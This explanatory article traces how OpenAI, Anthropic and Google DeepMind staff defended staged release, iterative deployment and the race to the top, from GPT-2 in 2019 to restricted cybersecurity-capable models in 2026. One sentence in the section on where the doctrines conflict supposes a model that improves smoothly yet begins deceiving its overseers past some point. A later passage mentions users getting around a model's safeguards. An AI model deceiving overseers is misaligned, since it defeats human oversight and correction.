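# How staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have defended their labs' deployment doctrines

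## What are staged release, iterative deployment and the race to the top?

Since 2019 the leading AI labs have argued in public for their decisions about when to let other people use their models. A few of these arguments have become deployment doctrines, meaning standing public arguments for when and how a lab releases models, and why this makes AI safer. Staged release means first releasing a weaker version of a model, or giving access to a few users, and looking for harm before wider release. Iterative deployment means releasing successive models to the public so that the lab and society can learn from each before the next. The race to the top is the idea that a successful lab with good safety practices puts pressure on its rivals to adopt them.

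OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. A group that left OpenAI at the end of 2020 founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google formed Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, in 2023 by merging its two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain. Staged release and iterative deployment come from OpenAI, and the race to the top comes from Anthropic. Google DeepMind has no equally well-known slogan, and the two labs that formed it mostly kept their early models private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that Google and DeepMind were the most frequent owners of fully closed systems.

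A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the lab cannot take it back. A lab can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The lab can then watch what users do and cut off their access. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models of its day. *Staged release*, a forum post, defines the term more narrowly, as a model that is plausibly better than any released model at some task that matters for misuse.

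### Staged release, and how its meaning changed

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May 2019, three months after it announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld all but the smallest version. In an update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), staff defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess the models and their effects. MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

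The argument for releasing a weaker model first is that it does less damage in the wrong hands than the full one. People who use and study it find misuse and flaws, and the lab has time to respond before the next release, for example by building detection tools or changing its plans. This works only if lessons from the weak model carry over to the strong one and nobody else can release an equivalent of the strong one in the meantime. With GPT-2, the second condition held because other groups chose not to publish. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and none had published a full-size version. By contrast, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts.

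In 2019, staged release meant publishing the weights of increasingly large versions of a model. Staged release in that sense soon became rare. In Solaiman's survey, language models above about six billion parameters mostly sat toward the closed end of the scale after GPT-2. A lab that never publishes weights can still widen access in stages. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers through an API in 2020, and its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes starting with a small user base, studying pilots of new uses, and then widening access.

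The term "staged release" carried over to the new practice, but it is now used more loosely. *Staged release* lists three things the term can now mean: releasing a weaker version first, releasing to a few users first, or releasing the full model with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines it only by who gets access, with outside auditors and expert testers ahead of the public. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) stretched it to cover releasing research papers first, an API next and the weights last. The lab may also no longer be the only one choosing the stages. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval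 customer by customer. The stages can also begin before any customer has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, for internal deployment (the lab's own use of a model it has not released) and for external deployment.

The change matters because a lab that publishes weights cannot reverse any stage and relies on the model being weak, whereas a lab that hosts the model relies on its own control. The researcher Toby Shevlane named the hosted approach structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as providing capabilities through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Limiting a model to a few early users therefore does little if the lab monitors them badly. The forum post is lukewarm about staging hosted models for a different reason. It argues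 that staging has little to smooth when each model is only slightly better than the last, and that a lab whose other precautions all worked would hardly need it. Its author did expect staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That point may have come in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

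### Iterative deployment

Staged release concerns the launch of one model or one family. Iterative deployment concerns the whole series, although once staged release came to mean widening access, the two began to overlap, and OpenAI's 2022 account describes both at once. The fullest early statement is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023. Its reasoning comes to four steps:

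1. The lab releases each model while the stakes are still relatively low.
2. Real use exposes faults and abuses that nobody predicted, and the lab applies the lessons to the next model.
3. Meanwhile people, policymakers and institutions see what the technology does, adjust the economy and write rules.
4. Since each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, the world meets no sudden jump, and nobody has to get everything right in one attempt.

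OpenAI has decent evidence for the feedback step. Its staff had prepared for political influence operations, but in a 2022 article they reported that people were also using GPT-3 to write spam about dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. They had capped the length of generated texts as a precaution, and a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. Research inside the lab might well have missed both findings. The evidence that society adapts is much weaker. In the same article, the staff wrote that they lacked a good understanding of their models' net economic effects, which is a problem if early release is meant to let the economy adjust.

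A single lab also has only partial control over whether there is a sudden jump, since that depends on what rivals release and how fast. Altman allowed for this sort of case by saying that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits, but he gave no threshold. In 2026 the company kept the doctrine and supplemented it. OpenAI's *Our principles*, published in April, presents work on society's resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment and adds that this is not the company's only safety strategy. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, tied the pace of development to new safeguards.

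### The race to the top

Anthropic's doctrine rests on the claim that safety researchers need frontier models. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A safety-minded lab therefore has to build frontier models itself.

The race to the top is also meant to influence other labs. A lab that sells well while taking visible precautions shows that caution does not ruin a business, and the precautions attract staff and customers. Rivals notice what they are losing and copy the practices, which leaves the whole industry safer than if the lab had never existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned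 down, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. He also counts on rivals adopting published safety techniques, and on published risk analyses improving public oversight. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The evidence about hiring is Amodei's word, but there is more evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's policies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that other companies followed within months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on catastrophic risk. A critical forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, agrees that the RSP was probably a substantial catalyst for similar policies, but calls Anthropic's presentation of it misleading because the policy did not strictly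 require a pause. The spread of similar policies also doesn't show that anyone is much safer.

Customers reward some kinds of safety. OpenAI's 2022 article reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred models trained to follow users' intentions, which its researchers had first built as alignment work. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a sceptical post, also grants that competition gets unreliable models fixed, because they upset paying customers. But customers can't tell when a lab guards its weights poorly, as they can when a model gives a wrong answer, so customer pressure probably works best on the least serious harms.

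### Where the doctrines agree and conflict

Defenders of all three doctrines assume that somebody will build this technology. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that others could reproduce GPT-2, so withholding it could only gain time. Altman wrote in 2023 that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The defence depends heavily on this premise, because if the technology is coming anyway, a lab is responsible only for the difference its own presence makes, which it can claim is an improvement. Each lab also helps make the premise true by building the technology itself.

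They also agree that labs learn more from experience than from planning, though they have not always meant the same kind of experience. OpenAI meant public use, while Anthropic in 2023 mostly meant experiments in training and testing models. Anthropic had kept its first Claude, trained in spring 2022, for research. By 2025 Amodei sounded much more like OpenAI when he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it.

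The labs disagree about whether to be more careful than a model's apparent power warrants. In 2019 OpenAI was, though it admitted that it was unsure of the decision. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, attributed "outsized caution" to what it considered a mistaken view, that AGI would arrive in one leap and everything before it was rehearsal. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Anthropic's 2023 essay had already raised an objection to this argument, that a world where AI safety is unsolvable might look like one where it is easy until very powerful systems exist. The disagreement therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour appears in mild form first. Steady growth in capability does not guarantee that it will, because a model could improve smoothly and still start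 deceiving its overseers only past a certain point. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 article, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

Staged release and the race to the top also differ over how a lab should use a lead. Under staged release a lead gives the lab time to wait, while under the race to the top it gives the lab influence, which the lab loses if it waits too long. Anthropic has acted on both views. Amodei says it delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay had a real commercial cost. In November 2026 he wrote that the race to the top works better when a lab is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argued that the gain exceeds the harm, based on his own judgement of Anthropic's record rather than a measurement. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it reasoned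 that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei's answer that autumn was to pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

### Official framings and personal positions

An official framing is the wording and reasoning of a lab's own published documents, while a personal position is what a staff member says in their own name. The two are hard to separate here because the same people often produced both. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the GPT-2 announcement. So did the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who was also first author of OpenAI's 2022 article. When such a person defends the doctrine on a podcast, their agreement with the official framing is not independent evidence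 for the doctrine.

Where a statement is published is only a limited guide to whether it is personal or official. Amodei published his pacing essays on his personal website, but in the first he commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's 2026 principles are a company document written in Altman's voice, and Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found their tone more personal than that of the company's 2018 charter.

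After OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to outsized caution, Brundage, by then a former employee, objected that the gradual release had already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports. OpenAI's official wording also differs between versions of its 2025 article. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version which states that OpenAI did not release GPT-2. Another version states that it "initially" did not release the model, which is closer to what happened.

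### Main statements and revisions, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Who | Statement or revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | Announces GPT-2 and publishes only the smallest version |
| May 2019 | OpenAI | Defines "staged release" |
| Nov 2019 | OpenAI | Publishes the full GPT-2 |
| Jun 2020 | OpenAI | Begins giving developers access to its models through an API |
| Mar 2022 | OpenAI | Describes starting with few users and widening access |
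| Feb 2023 | OpenAI | Sets out the case for gradual, continuous deployment |
| Mar 2023 | Anthropic | Argues that safety research needs frontier models |
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic | Issues the first RSP |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Issues its Preparedness Framework in beta |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Issues its Frontier Safety Framework |
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Recasts GPT-2 as "outsized caution" |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites the RSP and drops the promise to pause alone |
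| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | Expands iterative deployment to include resilience |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Ties the pace of development to new safeguards |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time |
| Sep 2026 | Amodei | Calls for pacing the frontier |
| Nov 2026 | Amodei | Proposes legislation, including speed limits on self-improving AI |

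## How did staff defend holding models back, from GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026?

In February 2019, OpenAI staff defended withholding a model for the first time, three months before they had a name for the practice. They had trained the model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue an opening line coherently for a page or more, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit about half its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

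On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a much smaller version of it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. Staff feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, including fake news articles, impersonations, faked social media posts, spam and phishing messages. They called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not yet say they would release the rest.

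### Nine months of stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and eventually published all of them, from smallest to largest. It released the third on 20 August, and Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the release of the fourth on 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's grounds for releasing this version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 117 million (later given as 124 million) | Researchers could experiment with it while the full model stayed private |
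| May | 345 million (later 355 million) | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million (earlier 762 million) | Staff had found useful applications and no malicious ones |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, with no strong evidence of misuse so far |

In May the staff also said their decisions took into account how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much work a person still had to do, how soon others might publish an equivalent, and how much demand there was for good uses. They admitted they were still unsure about some of these. They gave the two largest models to partners in AI and security research. They also published samples of all four models' output, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that outsiders could study the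 text without the weights.

The August follow-up contained the first real measurements. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had tested whether readers believed articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers wanted to imitate a disinformation campaign, so a person had picked some of the samples that readers saw. The 72% therefore measures what a propagandist could do with the model's help, and unselected text would probably have scored lower.

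OpenAI estimated that a detector of synthetic text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. If 100 out of 10,000 articles are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written articles, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten.

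Coordination went better than many critics expected, since none of the groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August had published the full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing the large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of Grover, their similar model. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI's latest release therefore set an informal limit on the size of model other labs would publish, and OpenAI raised that limit each time it released a bigger model.

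It's less clear that the evidence affected OpenAI's decisions. Staff wrote in August that the research on credibility made them more cautious about releasing language models, and in the same post they released a model more than twice the size of the last one. They said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the August model, could still change the plan for the final stage, but neither did.

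By November, the Cornell researchers had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI said the small gain over the August version made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had set that baseline itself by publishing the August version. Measured from the May version, the gain was 0.84 points, which OpenAI called significant. A lab that always compares its next release with its last one can justify a long series of small steps, and nothing in the GPT-2 process guarded against that.

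The other November findings were mixed. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the staff considered too low to rely on the detector alone. They had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. They acknowledged they couldn't be aware of every threat.

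Finding no misuse is weak evidence either way. It fits both the critics' view that GPT-2 was never dangerous and the view that the smaller versions were too poor to be worth abusing, which was the reason for releasing them first. OpenAI had also published the weights, so it could not directly see how people used them. By November the delay no longer protected much, because others had released larger models since August. OpenAI's staff wrote that they had kept to their plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

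### What the defenders said in 2019

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, and his colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell recorded a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The interview is titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*.

Brundage presented the decision as an attempt to start a norm. He said researchers had withheld models and code before, but OpenAI had done so explicitly because of possible misuse and had announced this to start a debate. He also said a text generator might matter even if it wrote no better than a person. GPT-2 worked at superhuman speed and scale, and a trained model is easy to copy, so its effects on society would depend on quantity as well as quality.

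In the same interview he said there was growing evidence of a "more sort of gradual world", rather than one where AI is no big deal until it suddenly is. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 explanation, reported by Fortune (2025), that its caution in 2019 came partly from staff who expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

Askell defended OpenAI's handling of the decision by saying that the staff did not feel comfortable releasing the model and were telling people so, and that people who disagreed could at least see how they had decided. This is a good answer to anyone who suspected concealment, but it doesn't show that the decision was right, because a lab can be completely open about a mistake.

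Clark compared OpenAI to a manufacturer whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, he said, but OpenAI had more or less led with its own. Journalists already thought that the harms of AI got too little coverage, and he wanted to test his hypothesis that giving them a concrete case would lead to a better discussion.

Irene Solaiman was first author of the technical report that OpenAI published with the August release. She and her co-authors made the most practical argument for holding the model back, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) summarises as buying time. Researchers would test the model for bias and prepare for misuse while society got used to language models.

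These arguments support two separate claims. Solaiman's is that the delay offered protection, which is wrong if the model was harmless or the delay changed nothing. Brundage and Clark were mostly arguing that the field needed practice, which could be true even if GPT-2 was harmless. Clark put this most clearly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* in August 2019, saying that a field that one day builds AGI will need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that if there are none, somebody has to generate them. This claim is much harder to disprove, since almost any outcome provides an example of something. But the example does harm if it puts people off.

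### Objections, and how well the replies held up

Some researchers called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Clark half conceded this in his lawn mower remark, when he said on the first day that OpenAI had designed its announcement around press coverage. He denied only the motive that critics assumed. But OpenAI's staff also joined outspoken critics on a live panel soon afterwards, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, which a pure stunt would not have required. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but doubted that the fanfare was warranted, even though his institute had adopted staged release for Grover. His view seems about right, because the process was defensible and the staff could have run it with much less publicity.

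A second complaint was that OpenAI had broken with open science. AI researchers normally publish their code and models so that others can check the results and build on them. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because that side of the debate had received little careful thought, though its author did not claim to know the right answer. OpenAI had outside defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

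OpenAI itself replied that biology and computer security had long debated when to publish dangerous work. The comparison supports having a debate more than it supports holding GPT-2 back. In security, a researcher who delays publishing a flaw is usually waiting for somebody to fix it, but there was no equivalent fix for the risk that GPT-2 would fool readers.

Critics also said that the model was too easy to copy. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use here because of this, but that it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI had conceded in February that the model could easily be copied, and had claimed only to limit who would copy it first and to gain some time for discussion. The claim held for about six months. On 20 August, OpenAI's staff wrote that no model of the full size was public. Nine days later, MIT Technology Review quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent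 master's graduate of Brown University who had recreated an open-source version.

Cohen also argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising text that the same models had written, so withholding them slowed detection more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's staff could answer that they had published a large set of outputs in May and given the full model to partners, including a group at the University of Texas at Austin that was studying detection. But OpenAI's own November results mostly support Cohen. Staff found that training a detector on larger models' output made it more accurate and robust, and they cited help with detection as a reason for publishing the full weights.

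### What the participants conceded later

Clark, by then at Anthropic, revisited the February 2019 post's predictions in *GPT2, Five Years On* (2024), a special edition of his newsletter Import AI. He wrote that every malicious use the post listed had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out much later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he and his colleagues had expected. He added that they had failed to predict what was probably the most disruptive use, which was churning out low-grade content to make money.

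He thought they had gone wrong partly by imagining what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Very few organisations have that much skill, and misuse grew when companies built simple interfaces that anyone could use. He also admitted that they had claimed too much on too little evidence. For instance, they had tested synthetic news on readers but had run no experiment to support the warning about impersonation.

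Clark's other two concessions are more open to question. He suspected that the slow release had encouraged replication because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and he named Grover, Salesforce's CTRL and OpenGPT-2 as examples. Grover is a poor example because its makers copied OpenAI's caution and used the model to study detection. OpenGPT-2 is a better one because Cohen, who helped build it, criticized withholding. Nobody can know how many copies would have appeared if OpenAI had published everything in February.

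He also argued that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so fast. By his estimate, GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and would have cost about $250 in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the essay in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) and put the 2024 figure lower, at around $20. The falling cost is a strong argument against trying to hold a model back for good, but a weak one against OpenAI's nine-month delay, during which it said that others would catch up.

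Clark still supported one proposal from the 2019 post, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He had become more sceptical of stronger measures, such as licences to develop AI, because he distrusted policies that rest on one confident forecast of risk. But he thought significant regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

Brundage conceded much less, and was still defending the gradual release in 2025. Solaiman still supported staged release but attached conditions to it. By 2023 she was describing it as one option among several for the whole field, and she warned that a lab has to prevent leaks between stages. She also thought that serious research on social effects usually takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. By that standard, the three months between the first two GPT-2 releases was not a long time.

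For his doctorate at Oxford, Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 people in the AI research community about this episode and two later attempts to control how researchers share their work. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, he found minor successes but slow progress overall, and resistance from researchers. His explanation, less personal than Clark's, is that rules about withholding work are hard to establish in a field that rewards publishing and expects people to share their software. If he is right, a quieter announcement in 2019 would have helped only a little.

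### The argument returns with Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called this unusual. Anthropic offered the model to a group of organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. According to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, the group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

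Anthropic's reason was that the model, though built for general use, was so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

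This is the company's official framing, whereas the 2019 record also includes individuals thinking aloud on the day. The company's core argument is still the one Solaiman made in 2019: a lab has a model that could do harm, others will probably have one before long, and the lab limits access so that people can prepare.

The reasoning is much stronger this time because the delay has a definite use. OpenAI hoped society would adapt to synthetic text, and by the end its staff were recommending public education and human judgement. Anthropic's partners can use the model to find a flaw and repair it before an attacker with a similar model finds it. This is also close to what Cohen had asked for, since the defenders get the best tool first. But plenty of software has no maintainer in Project Glasswing, and a repair helps only the people who install it.

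Anthropic also does better by the standards Clark set in 2024. He had regretted making claims without experiments, whereas Anthropic could point to vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers could check. It published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before done this for a model it was not selling. Clark had also found that misuse began only after simple interfaces appeared. Those now exist, so an attacker would not have needed an AI lab's skills to use Mythos Preview if Anthropic had released it.

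The old suspicion about publicity still applies, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good it is. Anthropic had far more to gain from that in 2026 than OpenAI did in 2019. But the evidence for holding a model back was also better in 2026, and at least some independent observers accepted it. Willison, who has no stake in Project Glasswing, wrote in the title of his post that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

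### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic later stopped relying on delay alone. By September 2026 it was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone, but offering Claude Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it had vetted. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. When a user asks Fable for high-risk help with cybersecurity or the life sciences, it declines or passes the request to one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Mythos has looser safeguards so security teams and researchers can do work that Fable would refuse.

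OpenAI's staff could not have done this with GPT-2 because they were publishing weights. They could really choose only which size to publish and when, and every user of a given size got the same thing. Anthropic keeps the weights, so it can decide what to allow for each customer and each request. Most people get most of the model's abilities without waiting nine months, which removes much of what critics disliked about the 2019 release. But the protection depends on safeguards that have to keep working. Outsiders could not use OpenAI's unpublished model unless someone leaked or copied it. The public can already use Fable, and a user who gets around its safeguards gets closer to what Mythos offers.

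The split also works only until another developer publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at finding flaws, since attackers can then use that one instead. Anthropic does not control when that happens. Clark's point about falling costs is stronger here than it was for GPT-2, because the division between trusted and ordinary customers is supposed to last, while OpenAI designed its delay to be temporary.

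Someone also has to decide which customers to trust. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model, because outside auditors might soften their findings if the lab could cut them off. Project Glasswing is by invitation, and Anthropic does the vetting for Mythos 5.1. The concern is smaller for a company fixing its own software, which has less reason than an auditor to flatter Anthropic. It is more serious when the same early users are the main outside source of information about how dangerous the model is.

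## How did OpenAI staff justify releasing early and often?

OpenAI's staff began to argue for early release once the company could withdraw a model after releasing it. This became possible in June 2020, when OpenAI began offering its main new models through an API. Mistakes now did less damage, and staff came to treat release as a way to learn. By 2025 they were arguing that releasing models generally makes AI safer.

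### How the argument grew

The March 2022 article on lessons from GPT-3 was fairly modest. Its eight authors included Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Jan Leike. They reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways that staff had not foreseen or had not expected to be common. They also admitted that they had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than they might have, because they had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project. They acknowledged being slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because they had no clear policy on them. They wrote that there was "no silver bullet for responsible deployment". In a footnote, they added that other developers need not copy OpenAI's approach, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

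In February 2023, Sam Altman made a much bigger claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published under its own name. OpenAI staff had said in 2022 that releasing models taught them about misuse. Altman said that releasing weaker systems first would make the arrival of AGI itself safer, by reducing the number of situations where the world has "one shot to get it right". He also attached conditions, calling for independent audits before new releases. He thought the most advanced labs might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and that it would probably be important for them to slow down together at critical moments.

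Some readers doubted that OpenAI would ever become more cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared Altman's essay to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil praises environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. This was a little harsh, since OpenAI was holding back the finished GPT-4 when Altman published the essay. But he had given no threshold for changing course, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was late in doing so.

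OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, the month after GPT-4 came out, states the case for iterative deployment plainly: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The doctrine still allowed for delay before release. *Our approach to AI safety* says that OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, that later models might need longer, and that policymakers and AI companies would have to make sure no one cut corners to get ahead.

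OpenAI's tone had changed by March 2025, when it wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The article does not repeat Altman's suggestions about limiting the growth of computing power or slowing down together. Altman had also promised to change course if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits, whereas the 2025 article says OpenAI would then work hard to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits. It might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release tools and technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. These options are sensible and more specific than anything in the 2023 essay, but the article assumes that OpenAI will find some way to release nearly everything.

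### The case for many small releases

The best-supported argument for early release is that laboratory research has limits. After the pilot study showed that capping GPT-3's output achieved little, OpenAI's staff came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. They also found that academic tests of language models often missed the problems they saw in practice, and they built new tests.

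However, most of these lessons came from a restricted release. OpenAI reviewed what developers wanted to use GPT-3 for, the pilot study involved a few customers, and the company had only recently ended its waiting list when the article appeared. The GPT-3 evidence therefore shows the value of some outside users, and it supports widening access slowly at least as well as it supports releasing early to everyone.

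Staff also argued that institutions need time to adjust. At the TED conference in 2023, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, why there wasn't a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging. Brockman replied that people overlook how AI becomes integrated with the world, and that this was one reason "it's so important to deploy incrementally" (quoted in The Hammock Papers, 2025). Altman told students much the same in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), saying that a lab that built AGI in a basement while the world walked along blindfolded would not be a good neighbour.

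In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman gave a practical reason for launching ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, even though the stronger GPT-4 had finished training in about August. He wanted the systems for serving a chatbot to be well tested before GPT-4 arrived. About 200 people had tried ChatGPT before the launch, and OpenAI had to pay them to use it. He did not expect the public to want it, but they did, and even the login system broke.

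ChatGPT's release did have the effects that early release is meant to have. The public had more than three months with a weaker model before GPT-4 came out, and governments and schools started paying attention. But OpenAI did not plan the release as a measured step for society, and Brockman badly misjudged how big a step it would be. A lab that can't predict which releases will have large effects can do little to keep the steps small.

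John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave a candid defence of small steps in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived within a year or so. Schulman said it might slow down training and deployment until it was pretty sure it could handle the system safely. When Patel pointed out that other companies would by then have similar models, Schulman agreed that the labs would need to coordinate, since otherwise each might compromise on safety to stay ahead. "We could pause further training. We could pause deployment," he said. He thought this was possible because so few organisations could train the largest models.

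Patel pressed Schulman on what the labs would be waiting for. Schulman said he didn't have a good answer and wasn't sure how they could keep up such an agreement for long. He hoped they would never need it. If everyone locked their models down and then released them, he said, there would be a "big buildup in potential energy". He would rather have all the labs keep releasing slightly better models, improve safety in step with capability, and slow down if things began to look scary.

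Schulman's version is better than the official one because it includes the condition that small steps are safe only if each one adds as much safety as capability. A lab that can't show this has a reason to wait, but he did not explain how anyone would measure this. He also treated a pause as labs' fallback if small steps stopped working, so the two approaches are compatible. The 2025 article, published ten months later, doesn't mention pausing.

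### The overhang argument

In the 2023 essay Altman also argued that it might be safer to reach AGI soon, because waiting could shorten takeoff, the period between the first AGI and systems far more powerful than it. Unused chips would accumulate in the meantime, creating a compute overhang that could turn gradual progress into a sudden leap. If the largest training run already uses half of the world's suitable chips, a lab that discovers a better method can at most double the size of the run before it has to wait for factories to make more. But if everyone holds off for a decade while chips become cheap and plentiful, and the largest run uses only a hundredth of them, the same discovery could lead to a run 100 times larger almost at once.

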